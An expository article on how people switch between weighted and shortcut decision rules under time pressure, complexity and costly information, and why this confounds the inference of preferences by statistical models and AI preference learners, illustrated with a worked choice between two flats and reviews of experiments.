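# When people change how they decide: telling stable priorities from the effects of time pressure, complexity and costly information

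## Decision rules and the problem they pose for inferring preferences

Preference inference is the attempt to learn what people value from what they choose. Transport planners use it to put a price on a shorter commute, marketing firms use it to decide which features a phone needs, and engineers use it to teach robots and other AI systems what their users want. Usually, a person picks one of two or more options, each with several attributes, and a statistical model uses many such choices to estimate how much each attribute matters to that person. A preference learner is any method or AI system that does this.

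Every preference learner needs an assumption about how people get from their values to a choice. The traditional assumption is that they weigh all the available information. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, objected in 1955 that such thorough procedures don't fit the limits of human thinking, and psychologists have since described many shorter ones. These shorter procedures make preferences harder to infer. If a person in a hurry looks only at the most important attribute, their choices will look like those of someone who cares about nothing else.

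### The rules, run on two flats

A decision rule is the procedure a person uses to turn their values and the information about the options into a choice. Many papers call these rules strategies, and the shorter ones heuristics. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats and scores each out of ten for safety, rent and light, with a higher rent score meaning lower rent. The weight of each scale is how much one point on it is worth to them.

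| | Safety | Rent | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Flat A | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat B | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Under the weighted additive rule, a person multiplies each attribute score by its weight, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Flat A totals 3.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.7 and flat B totals 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 7.0, so the person chooses B. The rule is compensatory, meaning that strengths on some attributes can make up for a weakness on another. B scores 0.5 lower than A on safety but 2.8 higher on the other two attributes combined. According to *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), theorists often recommend this rule as the correct way to choose.

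The lexicographic rule is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A person using the rule chooses by the most important attribute and considers the next only in a tie. A scores 7 on safety and B scores 6, so the person chooses A without considering rent or light. The rule is noncompensatory because strengths on less important attributes can't make up for a weakness on a more important one. B would lose even if it were rent-free and had excellent light. The size of the safety gap is also irrelevant because, as *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) explains, only the direction of the difference counts.

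Studies of factual judgement call the same procedure take-the-best. In these studies, the question might be which of two cities has more people, and the attributes are clues, ranked by how well they predict the answer. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) called the broader idea one-reason decision making. Questions about cities have correct answers, so a researcher can calculate the ranking of the clues in advance, but can't look up how much a stranger cares about light. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, a study of political choices, Banavar and Bansak (2026) therefore have to infer both people's weights and their decision rules from the same choices.

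A one-point lead on safety is a weak reason to pay far more for a darker flat, but the lexicographic rule picks that flat anyway. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) says this rigidity is why many researchers think of the rule as a handy shortcut more than as an exact rule. A less strict version, the lexicographic semiorder, treats small differences as ties. If one point of safety is too little to notice, the person compares the rents next and takes B.

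In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a person drops every option that fails a requirement on one attribute, then moves to another attribute, until one option is left. Someone who requires at least 7 for safety drops B at once. Someone who requires only 5 on every attribute keeps both flats after checking safety, then drops A because of its rent. In the version that Payne and colleagues use, people take the attributes in order of importance. Tversky's model is probabilistic, and The Behavioral Scientist's *Elimination by Aspects* calls a fixed checklist a simplification of it.

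Tallying is a cruder rule in which the person counts the attributes that favour each option, without weighting them, and chooses the option with the higher count. Here B leads by two to one, so the person chooses B.

Different decision rules often lead to the same choice. When one option is better on every attribute, weighted addition, tallying and the lexicographic rule all select it. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, describes a less obvious case. If the attributes are all yes-or-no, and each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller weights (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, say), then weighted addition and the lexicographic rule always lead to the same option. Choices like these can't show which of the rules a person followed, so a researcher needs conflict trials, in which two rules lead to different options given the same values. The choice between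 the two flats is a conflict trial for weighted addition and the lexicographic rule.

### What a learner makes of flat A

Now put the person under a deadline. They use the lexicographic rule and take flat A, though their weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A learner that assumes weighted addition has to find weights that put A ahead. Suppose it keeps rent and light in the right proportion, 3 to 2, and call the safety weight *w*. Rent then gets 0.6(1 − *w*) and light 0.4(1 − *w*). A is one point ahead on safety, six behind on rent and five behind on light, so A has the higher total only if

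*w* − 6 × 0.6(1 − *w*) − 5 × 0.4(1 − *w*) > 0

which comes down to 6.6*w* > 5.6, or a safety weight above about 0.85.

The true weight is 0.5, and the error is proportionally larger in the trade-off between safety and rent. A point of safety is worth about 1.7 points of rent under the person's true weights, but at least 9.3 under the inferred ones. If the learner compares two new flats, one scoring 7, 3 and 3 and the other 6, 7 and 8, it recommends the first by 6.4 to 6.2 when using a safety weight of 0.85. The second is better under the person's true weights, by 6.7 to 5.0.

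Working preference learners are less abrupt, because they allow for mistakes. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a paper on teaching robots, start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its lead in total value. For the flats it is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)))

where V is a flat's weighted total and β stands for choice consistency, meaning how reliably a person picks the option their own decision rule and values favour. With the true weights A trails by 2.3 points, and at β = 1 the model gives it about a 9% chance. One hurried choice of A therefore only nudges the estimate.

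With twenty such choices, however, allowing for mistakes doesn't help. Lowering β to zero raises the probability of A only to one half. If the person takes the safer flat most of the time in choices like this one, no level of carelessness can reconcile the true weights with the data, so the estimated weights have to differ from the true ones. The standard model typically has "no explicit model of attention", as Merker and colleagues put it, so it treats an overlooked rent and an unimportant rent in the same way.

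### Four explanations of one pattern

Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, use "lexicographic answering" to mean always picking the option that is best on one attribute, whatever the reason. This caution is sensible, because someone who keeps choosing the safer flat could be doing so for at least four reasons.

The person may value safety as a strict priority, so that no saving on rent would make up for any loss of it. Killi and colleagues report that researchers have linked preferences of this sort to basic needs and to environmental goals. Killi and colleagues also think a threshold version is more realistic than the textbook one, in which safety always comes first. In the threshold version, safety comes first only until it reaches an acceptable level, and the person then trades it off against other things. If the acceptable level is 8, both flats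 fall short and the person takes A. If it is 5, both flats pass and the person also weighs rent and light.

Alternatively, the person may give safety a very large but finite weight. With weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, A wins under ordinary weighted addition by 6.54 to 6.20. Even if B scored 10 on both rent and light, its total would reach only 6.40. This person would give up a point of safety for large enough gains in the other two, but both scores would have to exceed 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. Economists describe such preferences with steep indifference curves, each of which shows combinations a person finds equally good. Killi and colleagues point out that a survey with too narrow a range of rents or travel times can make such a person appear to refuse to trade at all.

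A third person has the original weights and would rather live in flat B. But they are short of time or have too much to read, so they decide on safety alone to save effort. The priority given to safety comes from this shortcut and is not part of their values.

Finally, a person may add everything up, favour B, and choose the safer flat through random error. Such errors can produce a consistent pattern by chance, especially when each person makes only a few choices. Someone with a 9% chance of error on each of three conflict trials has less than a one in a thousand chance of taking the safer flat all three times, but with a 40% chance of error, about one person in sixteen would do so. More generally, Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004), in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, point out that the logit model, which for two options has the same formula as the one above,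 is compatible with seemingly lexicographic choices and gives precise predictions of how often they should occur.

Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, describe survey respondents so opposed to road tolls that they reject every tolled route, however much time it saves. Their answers look like a strict priority, but some of them answer this way in the hope of influencing policy.

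How to treat the data depends on why people chose as they did. Hess and colleagues discuss the related case of people who always choose the same alternative. They argue that a model of people maximising their own satisfaction should include such choices when they reflect extreme preferences and exclude them when they come from a shortcut, at least if the aim is to estimate what people would pay. An AI system acting on someone's behalf needs to make a similar distinction. It should never trade away a priority the person holds as a value. But if it treats a shortcut the same way, it will keep finding them dark, expensive flats even though they care about light and rent.

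### What would tell them apart

In principle, two changes to the situation separate the explanations: lifting the deadline, and keeping the deadline but making flat B much better on rent and light, beyond the old ten-point range if necessary.

| Explanation | Deadline lifted | B made much better on rent and light |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority held as a value | Still A | Still A, however good B becomes |
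| Steep but finite weights | Still A | B, once the improvement is large enough |
| Simple rule adopted to save effort | Mostly B | Still A, since the person isn't looking at rent or light |
| Random error | Fewer choices of A, if hurry caused the slips | Fewer choices of A, since B's lead grows |

Making only one of these changes leaves two possible explanations, whatever the person does. Someone who still chooses A after the deadline is removed may have a strict priority or steep weights. If they still choose A after B improves, they may have a strict priority or may not have noticed the improvement. With both changes, each explanation corresponds to a different pair of choices, although the results are less clear-cut than the table shows.

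The hardest distinction to draw is between a strict priority and steep weights, because someone who refuses one offer might still accept a larger one. Hess and colleagues illustrate the problem with travel time. If the faster of two trains costs €4 more and saves 20 minutes, a traveller who takes it values time at €12 an hour or more, and one who refuses it at €12 or less. When a traveller accepts some offers and refuses others, the choices set both a lower and an upper limit on that value. When a traveller always takes the faster train, they set only a lower limit. The flats example has the same problem, since a choice of A fits any safety weight from just above 0.85 up to 1.

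People may also keep using a shortcut after its original cause is removed. If a researcher removes only the deadline, a person who still has twelve attributes to read, or has got used to checking safety first, may keep choosing A, and the researcher would wrongly infer that the choice reflects a priority. Continuing to choose A is decent evidence of a priority only once the other burdens have been removed too.

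Shortcuts and slips both predict a drift towards B once the pressure comes off, so the useful evidence is in the choices made under pressure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, slips move choice rates towards 50%, so a person whose values favour B should choose A at most half the time in a conflict trial. A person following the lexicographic rule would choose A nearly every time. Trials where one flat is better on everything also help, because a careless person will sometimes still take the worse flat, whereas a person following a simple rule carefully won't. The method in Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), *A shift in strategy or “error”?*, allows for either explanation.

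A simple rule can also mimic a weighted sum. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) describes a person who looks at only one attribute for each decision, picked at random with a probability equal to its weight. When choosing between the flats, this person looks at safety half the time and takes A, and looks at rent or light the other half and takes B. No single decision involves a trade-off, but over many choices the pattern resembles a slightly noisy weighted sum. Choices that look compensatory therefore don't prove that the person weighed the attributes against each other.

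### Why this is a confound

A confound is a second cause whose effects researchers can't distinguish in the data from those of the cause under study. Here the cause under study is the person's values, and the confound is the task conditions, meaning features of the choice situation other than the options' worth: the deadline, the number of options and attributes, the layout and the cost of information. Payne and colleagues draw much the same distinction between task variables, such as time pressure, and context variables, which depend on the options' particular scores.

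Task conditions affect which decision rule people use, and the rule affects their choices, so a learner that infers values from those choices can mistake a difference in conditions for a difference in values. Suppose two groups of renters have identical values, but one is searching in a crowded city where flats are gone within an hour and the other has a month to decide. If the hurried renters choose mainly on safety, a learner that assumes weighted addition will wrongly infer that people in the crowded city care more about safety. The same error can occur with one person, when an app learns from choices made on a crowded train and applies the result to a decision the person would spend a weekend on.

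Survey researchers face a similar problem. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, refers to the possible confounding of "non-attendance" with "low sensitivity", that is, of ignoring an attribute with caring little about it. The same difficulty appears in the version of the Bradley-Terry model that Merker and colleagues go on to build, which multiplies each attribute's weight by its own attention number. Only the product affects the choice, so a rent that matters but goes unread has the same effect as a rent that doesn't matter. More choices made under the same deadline don't help, because they only make the learner more confident in the wrong weight.

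## Why a person would change decision rule with the task

Task conditions can distort the values inferred from people's choices only if they change how people choose. The usual reason to expect such a change is that weighing everything takes work, while a shortcut saves some of that work but can lead to a worse choice. Whether the saving is worth it depends on the task. Payne and colleagues developed this argument in a 1986 report, a 1988 article and a 1993 book. They needed a way to measure effort that applied to every decision rule, and a way to measure how good the resulting choices were.

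### Counting mental steps

Their unit is the elementary information process, a small mental operation such as reading a score, comparing two numbers, adding or multiplying. A decision rule is a sequence of these steps, and its effort is the number of steps. To choose between the two flats, a person using the weighted additive rule reads six scores, multiplies each by its weight, makes two additions per flat and compares the totals, for a total of 6 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 17 steps. A person using the lexicographic rule reads the two safety scores and compares them, which takes 3 steps.

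These counts leave out the work of looking up the weights, as if the person already had them in mind. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) include it in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*. The person looks up a weight before each multiplication, so weighted addition takes 23 steps. The lexicographic rule takes at least 8, because the person first has to find the largest of the three weights. At 8 steps, it saves a little under two-thirds of the work, compared with more than four-fifths in the simpler count.

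### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

Payne and colleagues simulated ten rules on thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. They scored each rule by

accuracy = (V<sub>rule</sub> − V<sub>random</sub>) / (V<sub>WA</sub> − V<sub>random</sub>)

where V is the weighted total of the option that the rule, a random pick or weighted addition (WA) selects. A random pick between the flats is worth 5.85 on average, so choosing B scores 1 and choosing A scores −1. An average of 0.9 over many problems means that a rule achieves 90% of what weighted addition gains over guessing.

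The simulation imitated a deadline by capping the number of steps, at 50 in the strictest condition. When the steps ran out, a simulated chooser using weighted addition took the best option found so far, while one using the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects picked at random from the options not yet eliminated.

| Rule | Steps, no limit | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, very unequal weights | Similar weights, 50 steps | Very unequal weights, 50 steps |
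|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Adding scores without weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Tallying, two options at a time | 148 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Elimination, then weighted addition | 105 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

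With no time limit and very unequal weights, the lexicographic rule gets 90% of the benefit with under 40% of the steps. With similar weights it does much worse, and adding up the scores without weights gives a better balance of benefit and effort. Under the tightest time limit, weighted addition does very badly, because the chooser studies a few options thoroughly and never reaches the rest. Payne and colleagues conclude that a quick look at every option matters most when time is very short.

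The problems used for the table could include dominated options, which another option matches or beats on every attribute. Without such options, and with no time limit, the lexicographic rule scores almost the same as before (0.67 and 0.90), but adding without weights falls to 0.41 and 0.27, and tallying falls below 0.1. Someone who has already ruled out the dominated flats therefore has less to gain from adding without weights or from tallying.

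The accuracy measure is also based on the assumption that weighted addition gives the right answer. For a person who holds safety as a strict priority, the lexicographic rule would always give the right answer, and any mistakes would come from using weighted addition with finite weights.

### How a person might come to pick a rule

A person who wants the best trade-off between effort and accuracy seems to need to know how much effort each rule takes and how accurate it is before choosing one. Working that out is itself a decision problem that needs its own rule, and Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that this could go on forever. A common answer is that people learn from experience which rules work. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) describes this as using trial and error to approximately solve a problem that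 researchers often consider intractable.

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a simple version, strategy selection learning. Each rule *i* has an expectancy *q*, which reflects how well it has paid off, and the person uses each rule with a probability equal to its share of the total:

p<sub>t</sub>(i) = q<sub>t</sub>(i) / Σ<sub>j</sub> q<sub>t</sub>(j)

After each choice, the payoff *r* goes to the rule the person used:

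q<sub>t+1</sub>(i) = q<sub>t</sub>(i) + r<sub>t</sub>(i)

The other expectancies do not change. A rule that earns more gets a larger share of the total expectancy, so the person uses it more often, without comparing costs and benefits in advance.

Rieskamp fitted this model to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which 24 people guessed which of two shares would do better. Each of six clues cost 1 penny and a right answer earned 7 pence. Someone who bought all six clues could earn at most 1 penny, while a blind guess earned 3.5 pence on average. People who worked this out beforehand should have used take-the-best, or something equally frugal, from the start. But in the fitted model, people began with an average preference of 59% for weighted addition and 41% for take-the-best, and came to favour take-the-best with practice. The average starting expectancies were roughly 74 for weighted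 addition and 52 for take-the-best, so four successful uses of take-the-best, at 7 pence each, would put it ahead.

This is only modest evidence that people don't anticipate costs. Ten of the 24 people favoured take-the-best from the start, and some of the delay may be because everyone had to learn which clues were useful. Rieskamp also reanalysed an experiment by Bröder and Schiffer in which buying all the information cut the payoff by 48%. According to the fitted model, people in that experiment leaned towards take-the-best, at 61%, before their first choice.

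Bröder and Schiffer's experiment gives better evidence of habit. After 80 choices, they changed the payoffs for some participants. Among people who moved from a setting that rewarded take-the-best to one that rewarded weighing, Rieskamp classified only 27% as using a compensatory rule in the second half, compared with 70% of people who had been in the weighing setting from the start. If preferences work the same way, a renter who got used to deciding on safety alone when hurried could keep doing so after the time pressure ends.

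Strategy selection learning keeps one expectancy per rule, whatever the problem looks like, so it can't explain someone who weighs everything in one choice and takes a shortcut in the next. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how well each rule will do from visible features of the problem, such as the number of options. The value of using rule *s* is

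value(s) = E[payoff | s, problem] − γ · E[time | s, problem]

where E means the expected amount and γ is what a unit of time is worth to the person. The person updates both predictions after each use. Instead of always taking the rule with the best average prediction, they draw a plausible value for each rule at random and use the rule with the highest draw, so they keep trying rules they are unsure about.

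Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two procedures for sorting lists of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, and merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, people chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists but for no more than 30% of the nearly sorted ones. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a learner who tracked only how well each procedure worked overall would have kept choosing it. People can evidently match a procedure to a problem, at least when an experimenter teaches them two named procedures and asks them to pick one.

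Lieder and Griffiths also simulated the 1988 experiment by Payne and colleagues, in which people chose between gambles with and without a deadline. They assumed that each mental step took one second and that time was worth $7 an hour. The deadline increased the simulated use of fast, attribute-by-attribute rules by about 30%. Very unequal probabilities, which act as weights in this task, increased it by about 44%. The real participants had shifted in the same directions. Simple reinforcement couldn't have produced their shifts, because they received no feedback and the problem types came in random order.

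However, the model would produce this result even without a penalty for time. A deadline interrupts a slow rule before it finishes and so lowers its payoff, which gives even a person who cares only about accuracy a reason to switch. Deadline experiments are therefore poor evidence that people try to save effort.

In another experiment, Lieder and Griffiths gave 100 people four-minute blocks in which to win points from gambles, and arranged the payoffs so that studying a gamble usually wasted time. The share of gambles that people inspected fell from 37% to 19%, while their points per second rose. People also learned to pick at random mainly where every outcome was good, which boredom wouldn't explain, though it could account for the drop in inspection.

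### Deriving a shortcut from the cost of information

The theories so far start from a ready-made list of rules. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) instead tried to derive a shortcut from the effort of processing information. Their 16 participants sorted panels of symbols into two classes using three visual features, with 1, 3 or 5 seconds per panel. Their answers depended mainly on two of the features when they had 5 seconds, and almost entirely on one when they had 1 second.

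In the model that fits best, a person maximises

E[U] − (1/β) Σ<sub>j</sub> I(X<sub>j</sub>; S<sub>j</sub>) − (1/β<sub>U</sub>) I(A; S)

where E[U] is the expected rate of correct answers, I(X<sub>j</sub>; S<sub>j</sub>) is the number of bits of information the person takes in about feature *j*, and I(A; S) is the number of bits they use in turning what they have seen into an answer. Smaller values of β and β<sub>U</sub> make information more expensive. Because each feature has its own cost, a person short of time can drop a weakly informative feature and keep the best one, which amounts to take-the-best.

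A simpler version of the model, with a single cost for everything, doesn't predict this, because time pressure then weakens the influence of all the features together and never singles one out. The shortcut therefore depends on the assumption that people process features separately. People in the 1-second condition were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50% and the best possible score was 80%, so their answers were mostly noise. The same equation covers both weighing features and choosing by one, so it doesn't require a person to switch between separate rules. Single-mechanism theories take the same position.

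### Predictions for the flats

When a person choosing among *n* options with *m* attributes already has the weights in mind, weighted addition takes 3*nm* − 1 steps and the lexicographic rule takes 2*n* − 1. For the two flats with three attributes, these formulas give the earlier counts of 17 and 3. The gap grows with the number of options and the number of attributes.

**More options.** Each extra flat adds nine steps to weighted addition and two to the lexicographic rule, so choosing among ten flats takes 89 steps with the first rule and 19 with the second. The simulations by Payne and colleagues also count looking up weights and moving between items. In these, going from two options and two attributes to eight of each raises the total from 28 to 400 for weighted addition and from 21 to about 173 for the lexicographic rule. But instead of relying on safety alone, a person facing ten flats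 can eliminate most of them and then weigh the last few. The table shows that this combination keeps about 80% of the accuracy for two-thirds of the steps. A long list may therefore lead someone to start with a noncompensatory rule and finish with a compensatory one within a single choice.

Adding a fourth attribute to a choice between two flats adds six steps to weighted addition and none to the lexicographic rule. This makes the lexicographic rule more attractive, but it may also make it less accurate, because the top attribute usually has a smaller share of the total weight when there are more attributes. In an earlier simulation by Johnson and Payne, choosing on the most heavily weighted item stayed accurate as the number of items grew, provided the weights were very unequal. The theory predicts that only people with a dominant concern will clearly move towards choosing on one attribute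 as attributes are added.

A mild deadline should change little. In the simulations, weighted addition still scores about 0.9 with a limit of 150 steps. A severe deadline should push people towards rules that take in every option quickly, though which rule does best depends on the weights. Elimination by aspects does best when the weights are very unequal. When they are similar, the best rule can be adding scores without weights, which doesn't resemble a strict priority. People may also cope by carrying out the same steps faster, or by leaving out minor attributes and weighing the rest.

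With *n* options and *m* attributes, someone who weighs everything looks up *n*(*m* − 1) more scores than someone who decides on one attribute, or four more for the two flats. If each score costs *c*, weighing everything is worthwhile only when the improvement in the choice is worth more than 4*c* plus the effort of the extra thinking. Raising *c* should therefore make people read less, but reading less doesn't prove that they changed their rule. As Rieskamp notes, a person who weighs the evidence can stop as soon as nothing unread could reverse the result.

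People's priorities can also influence which rule they use, just as task conditions do, which makes their effects harder to separate. When one concern matters far more than the others, the lexicographic rule is nearly as good as weighing them all, so people have reason to use it even without any pressure. Someone who uses it with plenty of time and little to read is therefore more likely to have one dominant concern.

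### Measuring effort apart from the choices

Cost-benefit theories are easy to fit after the fact. If a person weighs everything, a theorist can say that the task was easy or that accuracy mattered. If the person takes a shortcut, the theorist can say that the task was hard. Unless someone measures effort independently, no pattern of choices could count against these theories.

Rath (2025), in *Effort-Based Strategy Selection in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, runs into this problem. Seventeen people watched 24 half-second frames of numbers for three options and then chose one. In Rath's model, the probability of choosing option *i* is

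p(i) = λ · p<sub>opt</sub>(i) + (1 − λ) · p<sub>sat</sub>(i)

where p<sub>opt</sub> comes from adding up all of an option's numbers and p<sub>sat</sub> from counting how often its number beats the others'. The best-fitting λ was 0.974, and Rath concludes that people added up the numbers on about 97% of trials because doing so took manageable effort. But λ is a single constant fitted to the choices. Effort appears nowhere in the equation, and Rath acknowledges that the experiment neither varied it nor measured it directly. Had λ come out at 0.2, the same theory could have explained the result by saying that adding was hard.

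Rath's comparison of the effort-based model with a rival, in which people give more weight to the higher-ranked numbers in each frame, isn't strong evidence either. Over 1,506 choices, the effort-based model has a negative log-likelihood (a measure of misfit, where lower is better) of 1,166, and the rival has 12,752. Guessing at random among three options would score 1,506 × ln 3, or about 1,655. The rival includes adjustable noise and should be able to do about as well as guessing, so its much higher score probably means that the fitting went wrong.

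Bettman and colleagues took a better approach. They trained seven adults to use six decision rules, then had them choose between job candidates on a computer that revealed information only in the order each rule required, so the researchers knew which steps each person was supposed to take. They estimated that a multiplication took about 2.2 seconds, reading an item 1.2 and an addition 0.8. A choice between two candidates with three attributes, the same size as the choice between the flats, took 25 seconds on average with weighted addition and 12.5 with the lexicographic rule. With six candidates and four attributes, the average times were 155 and 47 seconds.

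The step counts, with a separate time for each kind of step, explained 84% of the variation in how long choices took. When Bettman and colleagues instead used times from earlier studies of other mental tasks, the figure was still 81%. So a researcher can estimate how much effort each rule takes before seeing which one a person prefers.

The same people also made 12 choices with no prescribed rule. The three for whom arithmetic was relatively slow spread their reading less evenly across options and attributes, a pattern that usually goes with noncompensatory rules. The theory needs tests like this, which use people's measured effort to predict how they will choose, but seven people are far too few to settle the matter.

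Even good timings don't show whether people try to save time or effort. People's ratings of effort had a correlation of only 0.29 with the time they took, so a quick rule may not feel easy. Timings also don't show how much accuracy a person would give up to save a second. Lieder and Griffiths assumed that time is worth $7 an hour, but someone who cares a lot about finding the right flat may weigh everything for as long as the deadline allows.

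## Experiments with deadlines

Deadlines are easy to impose, and researchers have tried limits from 25 seconds down to half a second. People under a deadline may work faster, read less or change their decision rule. They may also make more mistakes, which can look like any of these other changes if a researcher only counts choices.

### Faster reading, less reading, a different rule

Payne and colleagues recorded what people read as well as what they chose. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs between 1 cent and $9.99. The gambles in a set shared the same four probabilities, which acted as weights. The screen hid each number behind a box that opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the researchers knew what each student read, in what order and for how long. Every student saw 20 sets twice, once with no time limit and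 once with a 15-second limit.

With a 15-second deadline, students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave 40% of their reading time to the most probable payoff, up from 37%. Payne and colleagues measured reading order with an index that is +1 for someone who always moves between payoffs of the same gamble and −1 for someone who always compares the same payoff across gambles. The index fell from −0.22 to −0.28, a shift toward comparing gambles on one attribute at a time. That pattern usually goes with the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects, so Payne and colleagues concluded that people had switched decision rules.

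The evidence for that last step is weak. The change in the index narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a related measure, how unevenly people spread their reading over the attributes, passed it. The type of gamble affected the index about four times as much as the deadline did. The index was −0.37 when one probability was much larger than the rest and −0.12 when the probabilities were similar.

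Payne and colleagues then gave ten other students 25 seconds. These students also read faster and opened fewer boxes, but their reading order didn't change. Payne and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their decision rule only if that isn't enough. This is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of two small groups, and a shift as small as the one at 15 seconds could easily be missed in a group of ten.

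*Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) reports three experiments in which people looked up clues on a computerised board before answering questions. The lexicographic rule best predicted their answers under high time pressure, while a weighted sum of all the clues was the best predictor under low time pressure. This held whether Rieskamp and Hoffrage limited the time for each choice or made slowness costly.

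In *When time is money* (1996), Payne, Bettman and Luce found that when delay was costly, people whose goal was accuracy ended up with lower expected payoffs than people whose goal was to save effort. This was probably because the accuracy-seekers kept weighing the options for longer than the extra accuracy was worth.

One objection to these experiments, raised in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Satisficing Decision Making* (Oh, 2017), is that when people can inspect only one item at a time, the display itself may encourage them to base their decisions on a single attribute under time pressure. Finding the rule that best fits a whole group also doesn't show how many people changed how they decide, or whether the rest weighed attributes as before or made more mistakes.

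### How errors can pass for a change of values

The two flats show why mistakes are a problem. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 1, a person takes the safer flat A about 9% of the time. Suppose a deadline raises this to 30%. Any of three changes could produce exactly that figure. The person may have the same weights but choose less consistently, with β falling to 0.37. They may instead care more about safety, with its weight rising to 0.72. Or they may use the lexicographic rule for a little under a quarter of their choices and weigh everything as before for the rest.

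Suppose that in a second pair of flats, the safer one scores 9 for safety, 5 for rent and 5 for light, and the other scores 5, 6 and 6. This time the safer flat scores higher by the person's own values, 7.0 to 5.5.

| | Takes the safer flat when their values favour the other | Takes the safer flat when their values favour it |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 9% | 82% |
| Deadline causes errors | 30% | 63% |
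| Deadline raises the safety weight | 30% | 93% |
| Deadline brings in the lexicographic rule | 30% | 86% |

Errors push the share of safer choices towards 50%, because a person who guesses takes each option half the time. The share therefore rises where it was low and falls where it was high. A greater concern for safety raises it in both cases, and so does a safety-first rule. A researcher with data from both cases can detect errors fairly easily, but will find it much harder to tell whether people are giving safety more weight or have switched to a safety-first rule.

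*Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021) applies this reasoning to gambles. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether deadlines make people bolder, more cautious or neither, and several compared only how often people took the riskier gamble. If that share rises from 40% to 45% under a deadline, people may have become more willing to take risks, or they may just be making more mistakes, which would move the share toward 50%. More mistakes would also make a group that took the riskier gamble 60% of the time when unhurried seem to become more cautious.

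### Preference, consistency and rule in one model

Olschewski and Rieskamp tested all three explanations on the same choices in two experiments. In the first, 43 current and former students chose from each of 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with up to 30 seconds and once with 2 seconds. Two seconds is very tight, since people in a pretest took a median of 1.8 seconds just to say which of two certain amounts was larger. In the second experiment, 60 students chose between gambles with up to four outcomes. Olschewski and Rieskamp set each student's time limit so that only the fastest quarter of that student's practice choices would have met it. The limit averaged 4.1 seconds, and the comparison was again 30 seconds.

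People took the riskier gamble slightly more often under time pressure. The share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40% in the first experiment and from 34% to 38% in the second. Random guessing alone could explain a rise of this size, since a person who otherwise takes the riskier gamble 36% of the time would reach 40% by guessing on about 29% of choices.

The model assumes that a gamble's value to a person is

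U = average payoff + *r* × spread

where spread is the standard deviation of the payoffs and *r* is the person's risk preference, which is negative for someone who dislikes risk. In the first experiment *r* averaged −0.39. A gamble with equal chances of 2 and 10 has an average payoff of 6 and a spread of 4, so its value to a person with that *r* is 6 − 0.39 × 4 = 4.44. They would rather have a certain 5. The probability of choosing gamble Y over gamble X is

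P(Y) = Φ((U<sub>Y</sub> − U<sub>X</sub>) / θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and θ is the amount of error. A larger θ means lower choice consistency.

The pairs differed in how far the riskier gamble's average payoff was above or below the other's, so they included both kinds of choice in the flats table. Under pressure, people took very unattractive risky gambles more often and very attractive ones less often, as they would if they made more errors. The estimate of θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the second. By the first experiment's estimates, if one gamble's lead is large enough for a person to choose it 84% of the time with 30 seconds, they would choose it only 68% of the time with 2 seconds. By the second experiment's estimates, the drop would be from 84% to 76%.

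Risk preference showed no credible change in either experiment. The second experiment gives the tighter estimate, with a 95% interval that allows a shift of at most about 0.12, compared with an average *r* of −0.57. The first allows a shift of up to 0.18 against an average of −0.39, so on its own it couldn't rule out a fairly large change.

The second experiment also included pairs in which one gamble was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. With 30 seconds, people took the worse gamble 3% of the time when it was the riskier one and 17% of the time when it was the safer one. The deadline raised these figures to 10% and 22%. A change in risk preference wouldn't explain these increases, so they are good evidence that people made more mistakes.

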